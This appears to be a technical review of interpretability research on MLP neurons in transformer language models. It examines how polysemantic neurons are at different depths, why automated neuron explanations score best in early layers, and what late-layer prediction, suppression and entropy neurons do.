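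Pythia's first MLP block can't detect phrases. If its neurons have the same large weights and negative biases as those in the second layer, something other than phrase detection must cause them, at least in the first block. Nobody has reported whether they do.

### How well the premises hold

It is hard to dispute that useful phrases outnumber neurons, but this doesn't show that middle layers have neurons to spare. Voita and colleagues argue that it is fine-grained semantic concepts, which belong to the higher layers, that are too numerous for dedicated neurons. There may be few contexts as broad as "French", but middle layers also process narrower meanings. A few context neurons could therefore be dedicated while most of the other neurons in those layers are shared.

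Counting the features in each layer would help answer this question. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions. The paper tests the method on toy models that represent 20 features with five neurons. The method is less reliable when the autoencoder is very large, because single features split into several.

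Nor is a shortage of neurons necessary for sharing. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained toy networks to detect every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were present at a time. There are 4,950 pairs. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one each, training produced networks in which every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, and with an illustrative bias of 0.05 their activations are:

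| Inputs present | Both weights positive (P) | Only first positive (Q) | Only second positive (R) | Both negative (N) | $4(P + N - Q - R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column detects the pair, although no single group does. The other 98 inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Newgas attributes the result partly to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many neurons. If language models behave similarly, the number of features in a layer is a poor guide to how much those features share neurons. This kind of sharing also works without a negative bias, so the weight statistic could miss it.

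Phrases of a fixed length are mutually exclusive by definition, but contexts are often mutually exclusive too. A passage is seldom in both French and German, and a source file is seldom in both Go and Java. If only exclusivity mattered, French and Go could share a neuron with very little interference. Importance and gradual evidence must therefore explain why they apparently don't.

The evidence for those two premises is mixed. Removing a French neuron from the largest Pythia model hardly affected its predictions of French, so it is hard to argue that this particular neuron had to be free of interference. Gibson's neuron for Commonwealth English adds up many weak clues, as the argument requires, but it is in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding up weak clues requires dedicated neurons, some of them should be in early layers.

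### Separating feature type from depth

Researchers could partly test whether feature type explains the difference by comparing neurons for the same type of feature across the layers of existing models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and negation. These neurons were not concentrated at any depth, so researchers could count the unrelated triggers of plural neurons in early and middle layers. If the early ones had many more, feature type could not be the whole explanation. But nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so the count could miss rare triggers.

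A synthetic language would remove that difficulty, because its designers would know every feature. They could give phrases and contexts the same frequency and the same effect on the loss, and then train two versions of a small transformer. One would be ordinary. In the other, the first third of the layers would have no access to earlier tokens, so the model could not begin to detect either phrases or contexts until the middle layers. The score that Jermyn and colleagues used would measure sharing:

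$$r = \frac{\max_j a(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, a(F_j))}$$

Here $a(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to ten scores 0.1. A context takes a passage of text to establish, so for contexts $a(F_j)$ would have to be an average over many passages.

If feature type causes the sharing, phrase neurons in the altered model should score low even though they are now in the middle layers, and context neurons in the same layers should score high. If depth causes it, phrase neurons should score higher in the altered model's middle layers than in the ordinary model's early layers, and phrase and context neurons in the same layer should score about the same.

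## Why do automated explanations fit early-layer neurons best?

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, and measured how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. The fit was best in the early layers and worsened with depth. This seems to conflict with the idea that early-layer neurons respond to many unrelated phrases, since short descriptions should fit such neurons badly and fit the dedicated neurons of the middle layers well. But a neuron can be easy to predict without being monosemantic, and early neurons are easier to predict because they depend mostly on nearby words.

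### How GPT-4 explains a neuron

In this method, summarised in Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-4 acts as both explainer and simulator. As the explainer, it receives text from the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that most strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". As the simulator, it receives only the description and some new text, and estimates the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

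The explanation score is the correlation between the estimates $\hat{a}_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

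Bills and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could stand in for the neuron inside the model. Let $D$ be the average change in the model's next-token probabilities when other values replace the neuron's real activations. The ablation score is then

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than a constant value. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

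The score also depends on the test text. Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one on random text and a "top-and-random" score on five top-activating passages and five random ones.

### The fall with depth in GPT-2 XL

Most automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons (6,400 per layer) fitted poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8.

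Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores fell with depth, and fell sharply as the model under study grew. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

The average score for one layer roughly shows where the fall happens. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, almost the same as the whole-model average of 0.151. Counting from zero, ten layers come before it and 37 come after. If both figures come from the same kind of test, the first ten layers must, on average, exceed the whole-model average by nearly four times as much as the last 37 fall short of it. The high scores are therefore concentrated in roughly the first fifth of the model, which is also where Gurnee and colleagues inferred the most sharing in Pythia.

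In another experiment, Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of the layer's neurons, that GPT-4 could explain better than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones. After several rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

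We would expect this if layer 10 represents describable features spread over several neurons, because the right combination of neurons could cancel out unrelated triggers. However, the procedure searched for high scores, while the average of 0.147 covers unselected neurons. The gap shows that layer 10 contains easily described directions, but not that they account for most of what its neurons do.

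### How a polysemantic neuron can get a near-perfect score

Top-and-random text can make a polysemantic neuron look much simpler than a monosemantic one. Suppose a "whale" neuron activates with strength 10 on the word "whale" and with strength 1 on 2% of all other tokens, which come at the ends of unrelated phrases. Suppose also that a "court" neuron activates only in texts about court cases, with strength 5 on 21 of every 64 tokens.

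GPT-4 might describe the whale neuron as responding to "whale" and the court neuron as responding to texts about court cases. The simulator would then predict activation on every "whale" for the whale neuron, and equal activation on every token of a court text for the court neuron. If one token in 100,000 is "whale" and court cases make up 1% of all text, the scores are as follows:

| Test text | "Whale" neuron (polysemantic) | "Court" neuron (monosemantic) |
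|---|---|---|
| Five top passages and five random ones, 64 tokens each | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Ten million tokens of random text | 0.22 | 0.57 |

In the top-and-random test, "whale" appears once in each top passage, and only about 13 of the other 635 tokens activate the whale neuron. Those activations are weak, so missing them barely lowers the score. The random text contains 100 occurrences of "whale" and 200,000 weak activations that the description doesn't cover. Scoring on random text ranks the two neurons correctly, but a short sample would not work, because 640 random tokens have less than a 1% chance of including "whale".

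The court neuron scores only 0.44 because its description identifies the right passages but not the right tokens within them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the highest score that such a description can reach. Let $V$ be the variance of the neuron's activations over all tokens in the test, and let $V_{\text{between}}$ be the variance that remains when we replace each activation with the average for its passage. The ceiling is then

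$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V}}$$

For the court neuron this comes to 0.44, so the simulator has already done as well as it can without more detail. Chen computed the ceiling for 400 real GPT-2 XL neurons on the top-and-random text, and the average was 0.288. The average score from GPT-4's simulations of the same neurons was 0.160. A rule that simply predicted activation throughout the five top passages and nowhere else would have scored 0.227, without any description at all. (GPT-4 did not know which passages were the top ones.)

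This ceiling affects context neurons most, so a low score in the middle layers is weak evidence that features are mixed there. But top-and-random scoring can't fully explain why scores fall with depth, because scores on random text seem to fall too.

### Later neurons depend on more of the text

As a simpler baseline, Bills and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a table of its average past activation for every token. The table does not use context, so its accuracy indicates how much a neuron's activation depends on the current token alone.

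*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar baseline layer by layer. It studied a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which uses the nonlinearity from *Softmax Linear Units* that makes neurons easier to interpret. The paper's own method takes the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and turns them into a graph of token patterns. It trims each example to the shortest stretch of text that still produces at least half of the original activation, finds which remaining tokens matter, and tries likely substitutes for them. The graph can predict activations on new text, so no language model has to write or interpret a description.

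They built each graph from ten of a neuron's top 20 examples, then used the other ten to test how well it predicted which tokens would activate the neuron to at least half of its maximum. They also built two lookup tables from the same ten examples as the graph, one for single tokens and one for exact sequences of a token and the five before it.

| Layer | Graph, F1 | Token table, precision | Token table, recall | Sequence table, recall |
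|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

Foote and colleagues attribute the fall to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which a wider range of tokens can express. The token table's results support only part of this explanation. Its recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.81, so even in the last layer, about four fifths of the strong activations were on tokens the table already listed. Its precision more than halved because those tokens also appeared many times without activating the neurons. The table mainly lacked information about the contexts in which a token activates a neuron.

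Two other results support this reading. When Foote and colleagues removed the preceding text token by token, they had to keep much more of it to preserve activations in later layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 128 random neurons from each of its 32 layers and calculated how much each input token contributed to the neurons' strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

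The rising recall of the sequence table is harder to interpret. Foote and colleagues suggest that neurons in later layers need longer and more specific context. Repeated boilerplate among the top examples would also raise recall, because an exact six-token sequence from one example would reappear in another.

A neuron can depend on more context without having more meanings. Foote and colleagues found one that activates on a wide variety of apparently unrelated tokens when they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text. A list of those tokens would make the neuron look highly polysemantic, but a single rule about repetition covers all of them. Conversely, a neuron in Pythia's first MLP block has one fixed activation for each token, so a complete lookup table would predict its activations perfectly even if it responded to a thousand unrelated words.

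The graphs show some polysemanticity. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish phrase. But every test example came from the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, so weaker triggers could not lower its score in any layer.

### A dip instead of a fall in Llama

The pattern changes with a better explainer. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average explanation score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rose again. If explanation scores measured polysemanticity, the most polysemantic layers would be close to where context neurons are supposed to appear.

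Their method differs from that of Bills and colleagues in several ways that raise scores. They had the explainer write 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the best. They trained a small model to simulate activations. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a gated neuron with a different meaning for each sign would not score lower for having two. Their test text was weighted even more towards strong activations, with 20 top examples and five random ones.

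The dip appeared with three different explainers, so it is unlikely to come from any one of them. The simulator is a more likely source of distortion. Choi and colleagues warn that it may have learned links between descriptions and activations during training that a person would not recognise. On 100 random neurons, their descriptions scored an average of 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with a larger model without that training.

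An average can also hide different kinds of neuron in one layer. A layer where half of the neurons score 0.9 and half score 0.3 has the same average as one where every neuron scores 0.6. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters. We would expect two clusters near the middle of the model if some neurons there are dedicated to describable features while others are mixed or depend on something harder to put into words. The scores alone can't show whether the low-scoring neurons are mixed or hard to describe.

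### What the highest-scoring descriptions miss

Even the best-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL often activate on text that their descriptions don't cover. Huang and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other passages that activated the neuron.

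Only 64% of the text that fitted a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated a neuron fitted its description. The F1 score averaged 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, failed to activate in a sentence about Thursday but activated in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, a higher explanation score did not mean fewer errors, but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

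We would expect the 50% figure if many of these neurons resembled the whale neuron. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however faint. Their averages also pool neurons from different layers, so they don't show whether early neurons have more hidden triggers than late ones.

Huang and colleagues explain why the original test missed such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong half the time, but the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 0.1% of passages contain it, the chance is about 0.5%. EleutherAI makes a similar point about a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" is too broad, but correlation scoring favours such descriptions because they cover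 every activation.

They also tested whether the descriptions pick out neurons that the model uses. For example, they recorded a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and substituted it for the neuron's activation on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons in this way for several concepts. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they activated on the relevant words had a much larger effect.

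These effects were strongest in the first layer. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons across several consecutive layers to see any effect. Early neurons were both easier to describe and more directly tied to the behaviour in these tests, probably because first-layer activations closely reflect the current word, so swapping them is close to swapping the word itself.

Top examples can also mislead if they all come from one source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single coordinates in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, coordinate 221 was highest for those about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, it was highest for sentences that begin with a date, and in novels, for people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The paper reports an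 average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four text collections.

Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for these coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. A recognisable theme among top examples therefore does not show that a coordinate is special. The coordinates are from BERT's residual stream, which has no privileged coordinate system, so their similarity to random directions is less surprising than it would be for MLP neurons. The researchers looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, and thought that the same illusion occurs there.

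### High scores without any training

Features near the input can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models with copies that had randomized weights, using sparse autoencoders to extract features from both. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict whether marked tokens activated the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, although the gap was larger in small models.

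What differed was the kind of feature. For each one, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature that activates on one token and 3 for a feature that activates equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, because their features mostly continued to activate on one or a few tokens.

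A random network scrambles its input but doesn't combine words into abstract concepts, so a feature that detects one token can persist through many layers. Descriptions of such features are short and accurate. In a trained model, high scores in the early layers may partly reflect how little the model has transformed its input by then. Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features, not MLP neurons, but Ye and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random neurons in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that neurons have the same problem.

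### Polysemantic, abstract or badly described?

OpenAI acknowledged that a poorly explained neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. The explainer might also have missed a simple answer. Choi and colleagues show five descriptions of a neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. Another referred to particular capital letters and scored 0.28, and the other three scored below 0.1. A researcher who had asked for only one description would probably have concluded that this neuron was hard to explain.

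The scores also depend on the simulator. Chen gave GPT-4's original descriptions of the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons to Jev, a commercial model that selects from fixed answers. The average score rose from 0.160 with GPT-4 as the simulator to 0.197 with Jev, and it dropped to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, and more so than the scores from GPT-4's simulations had indicated.

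These weaknesses can explain a fall in scores with depth only if they affect neurons in later layers more. That is plausible, since the explainer can describe a phrase by quoting it but has to infer a rule about context from a few short excerpts. A human expert who described 100 of the Llama neurons tended to struggle with the same ones as the automated explainer, and scored slightly lower overall. The difficulty is therefore not specific to one language model, although the expert worked from the same top examples and could revise each description to raise its score.

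Dependence on context is the best-supported cause of the fall in scores across the early layers. It explains the falling precision of the token table, and it appears in both Foote and colleagues' small model and Llama. It can't explain why Llama's scores rise after layer 11, because the need for context continues to grow there. Polysemanticity may contribute to low scores at any depth, but the scores don't show that it increases with depth, since the early layers could be the most polysemantic and still score highest.

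Repeating the search for explainable directions in every layer could help show whether later neurons score lower because they mix features or because their features are more abstract. If the directions scored about 0.7 in every layer while the scores of single neurons fell with depth, each layer would contain describable features, and the neurons would probably be mixing them. If the directions' scores fell too, the features would be getting harder to describe.

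Evidence from BERT somewhat favours the view that features in later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method, SASC, that summarises the word sequences that most activate a feature and then checks whether new text written to fit the summary also activates it. They applied SASC to features that earlier researchers had separated with a sparse dictionary, a technique similar to a sparse autoencoder, and the scores still worsened in later layers. But SASC works from short sequences, so a feature that needs a paragraph of context would score badly even if a person could describe it in a few words.

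## Do late-layer neurons mix features again?

Many neurons near the output of a language model raise or lower the probability of one recognisable set of tokens, such as years, in texts on very different subjects. These neurons might seem as mixed as the phrase neurons of the early layers if judged only by those texts, but they might seem to have a single function if judged by what they add to the residual stream. However, neurons with a clear function are a minority in most of the models studied, and researchers know much less about the rest.

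### Mixed inputs and mixed outputs

A late neuron that activates in texts about pop charts and in texts about passports is polysemantic on the input side if the model represents nothing that the two have in common. It is polysemantic on the output side if its output vector promotes unrelated tokens, such as years and cheeses. Because the output vector is fixed, a positive activation promotes both "1970" and "cheddar" whether the text is a history book or a recipe, and the rest of the model has to determine which is plausible.

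A neuron can be mixed in only its inputs or only its outputs. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" in texts about password cracking and about the Gospels has mixed inputs but a single output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a faithful description of a feature should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output.

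It is also less obvious what counts as an input feature in late layers, where the residual stream contains the model's guesses about the next token. For example, "The single peaked at" and "Please enter your passport" come from unrelated texts, but the next word in both may well be "number". A neuron that activates in both places is monosemantic if "the next word may be 'number'" is a feature, but someone who sorted the preceding text by subject would count two features.

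### Retokenization and human ratings

The retokenization hypothesis implies that some late neurons have narrow functions. Besides the neuron that continues "st" with "rag", Elhage and colleagues found one that activates on "n" and promotes "app", the next piece of "nappies". They compare such neurons to extra vocabulary items that are available only after certain preceding tokens.

The modified nonlinearity in their models is the softmax linear unit:

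$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and the softmax makes large entries suppress small ones. For example, the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature carried by one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps almost all of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its original strength.

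However, the models also needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and this step can restore the features that the nonlinearity shrank. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. A late neuron in such a model could therefore represent one clear feature when strongly active and other features when weakly active.

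The study's human ratings could have shown whether late neurons are more mixed. Graders judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five ordinary and five with the new nonlinearity, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons from the ordinary models passed, compared with about 60% from the models with the new nonlinearity. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% passed, respectively.

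Elhage and colleagues reported these results by model size, not by layer. Four of the ordinary models had more than one layer, which gives 240 neurons, or about 80 for each third of the depth. That would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 15 percentage points between early and late layers. They later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron's strongest activations show only whether it is monosemantic when it activates strongly.

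### Neurons that recur across training runs

Two training runs are unlikely to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron by chance, so a neuron that recurs is a good candidate for having one meaning. To find such neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models, the researchers behind *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* ran 100 million tokens through each model and correlated the activations of every neuron $i$ in the first model with those of every neuron $j$ in each other model $m$. They then calculated

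$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one layer. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5, a threshold that they acknowledge has no principled basis. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%.

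A neuron's best match in another model tended to be at a similar depth. The main families in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from zero, also occur at different depths:

| Family | What defines it | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Activates on one word or word fragment | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Position | Activates according to the token's position | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | Activates according to the token before, for example if it contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
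| Syntax | Activates on plurals, negation or verb forms | No particular depth |
| Prediction | Promotes a related set of tokens | Second half, until near the end |
| Suppression | Suppresses a related set of tokens | Last few layers |

Other neurons are semantic, including separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Of the 26 letters, 18 have a unigram neuron that activates most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

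Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers are prediction neurons, suppression neurons or partition neurons, which promote one part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up that tracked five models through training, found that universal neurons appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them remained universal at later stages of training. The presence of these stable, recurring neurons suggests that not every late-layer neuron is an arbitrary mixture of features.

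The other 95 to 99% of neurons typically have inputs that follow a bell curve before the nonlinearity, whereas universal neurons usually have negative inputs with occasional large positive ones. A sum of many weak, unrelated signals would produce a bell curve, but so could one feature that varies by degree. This comparison is between neurons within the same layer, so it doesn't show that mixing increases towards the output.

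### How an output vector reveals a job

Geva and colleagues rank the vocabulary for each neuron by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into token scores. In a one-layer model, no later layer can use a neuron's output, so this product fully describes what the neuron does, apart from the effect of normalisation. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that activates on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. By this measure, the neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words, as expected if the base64 text continues.

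To find jobs automatically, the researchers behind *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked at how a neuron's effects are distributed over the vocabulary. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate, and skew measures whether they lie mostly on one side. The following calculation uses an invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

| Change in token scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
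|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for ten years, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| −1 for ten years, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| +1 for half of the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 for five years and five cheeses, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Small random changes (a bell curve) | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

High kurtosis indicates a prediction neuron if the skew is positive and a suppression neuron if the skew is negative. A partition neuron has high variance. For example, one partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

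But the neuron that promotes years and cheeses has exactly the same statistics as the one that promotes only years. Counts of prediction neurons based on kurtosis and skew therefore can't rule out mixed outputs. For the universal neurons, the researchers also tested whether the affected tokens share a property. If a fraction $\beta$ of the vocabulary has the property ($y = 1$), the score is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(u \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(u \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(u)}$$

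where $u$ holds the neuron's effects on all tokens and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. If the promoted years are the only years in the vocabulary, the property "is a year" scores 1 for the pure neuron and about 0.5 for the mixed one. Many universal neurons turned out to have very clear jobs, including one that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050.

Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of GPT-2 Medium until the last few layers, where suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. The pattern was similar in all five GPT-2 Medium training runs and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models are an important check because they use separate matrices to embed tokens and to score them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, which might have produced the pattern by itself.

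The neurons that suppress years were much more active when the next token was a year. The researchers think such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. If so, their inputs share a feature that the subject of the text doesn't reveal.

### The neuron that predicts " an"

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and neuron 892 in layer 31 promotes the token " an" (the space is part of the token). The researchers who discovered it tested the model on a prompt about picking an apple, and " an" got a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an". Copying the neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restored 50% of the original difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Copying the output of the whole MLP block restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution.

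Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gave unusually high values for " an" and a few variants, such as " An" and "an". In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model ranked " an" first more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always did at the highest activations. Judged by its effect on the output, this neuron is almost completely monosemantic.

The neuron's inputs are as varied as the sentences that can precede " an", but in all of them a word beginning with a vowel sound is likely to follow the article. The input weights also point towards " an", though less strongly than the output vector does, so the neuron seems partly to amplify a prediction already in the residual stream.

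Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, examined how different contexts activate neurons of this kind, which they call next-token neurons. They scored each neuron by the largest dot product between its output vector and any token's embedding. For most tokens in GPT-2 Large, the best-scoring neuron was in a late layer, so they took the top 40 neurons from each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most strongly. They then calculated how much each attention head contributed:

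$$\text{contribution of a head} = h \cdot w$$

where $h$ is the head's output and $w$ is the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

A neuron for "number" receives input from one attention head in phrases about rank, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". A neuron for "as" receives input from a head that is active in "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as". Each of these neurons has one output but receives input from different parts of the model.

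The examples are clearer than the average result. GPT-4 described when each head was active and used the description to classify new prompts. For GPT-2 Large, GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" answers were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for heads that feed randomly chosen late neurons. Switching off a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, but the changes were small. Neo and colleagues also chose about 200 of the 25,600 neurons in those five layers for their strong link to a token, and looked only at those neurons' strongest activations. Any of these neurons could have unrelated uses at lower activations.

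### Promotion first, suppression last

Prediction neurons appear at about the depth where the model begins to settle on a next token. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. The first is detokenization. In the second, the model builds features from the context (feature engineering). From about halfway through the layers, many components jointly turn those features into candidate tokens (prediction ensembling). The final layers remove features that would add noise to the prediction (residual sharpening).

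To locate the third stage, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer and compared each resulting prediction with the model's final one. The two hardly converged during feature engineering, but began to converge quickly where prediction neurons became common. Across 11 models, prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers.

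Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Doing either to middle layers changed the predictions little, but deleting the first layer ruined them, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. The MLP blocks' outputs were largest near the end of the model. Late neurons therefore have a large combined effect on the prediction, even though most of them have no identified function. The researchers caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that different kinds of token may be processed differently.

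To test whether prediction and suppression neurons work as an ensemble in GPT-2 XL, researchers used probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Each probe used one or more of 32 such neurons. Probes on groups of neurons outperformed every single-neuron probe, and probes on groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model itself.

This resembles the early-layer result for "social security", where adding up three neurons cancelled out their unrelated triggers. The late neurons might also be unreliable because they respond to unrelated triggers, or each might be a noisy detector of only "ing". Lad and colleagues didn't examine what else activates these neurons, so either explanation could account for why groups do better than single neurons.

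The share of prediction and suppression neurons varies a lot between models. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons about 25%. These shares are five to eight times those in GPT-2, which implies that each type makes up roughly 2 to 5% of a layer there. Most GPT-2 neurons, even in the late layers, therefore belong to neither type.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

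Some late neurons have a single job that a list of promoted tokens can't reveal. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which make the model less certain without favouring any token. These neurons depend on the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation $s$. Leaving out constants, the score of token $w$ is

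$$\text{score}_w = \frac{e_w \cdot h}{s(h)}$$

where $e_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and $h$ is the final residual stream. An entropy neuron has a large output vector in a direction that barely affects $e_w \cdot h$ for any token. It still increases $s$, which shrinks every score. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and no others matter, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Doubling $s$ reduces the scores to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ranking stays the same.

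In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the token scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activation, first letting $s$ change and then holding it constant. Holding $s$ constant made a large difference to the effect of fixing six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer, which confirms that the entropy neurons act mainly through the normalisation. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

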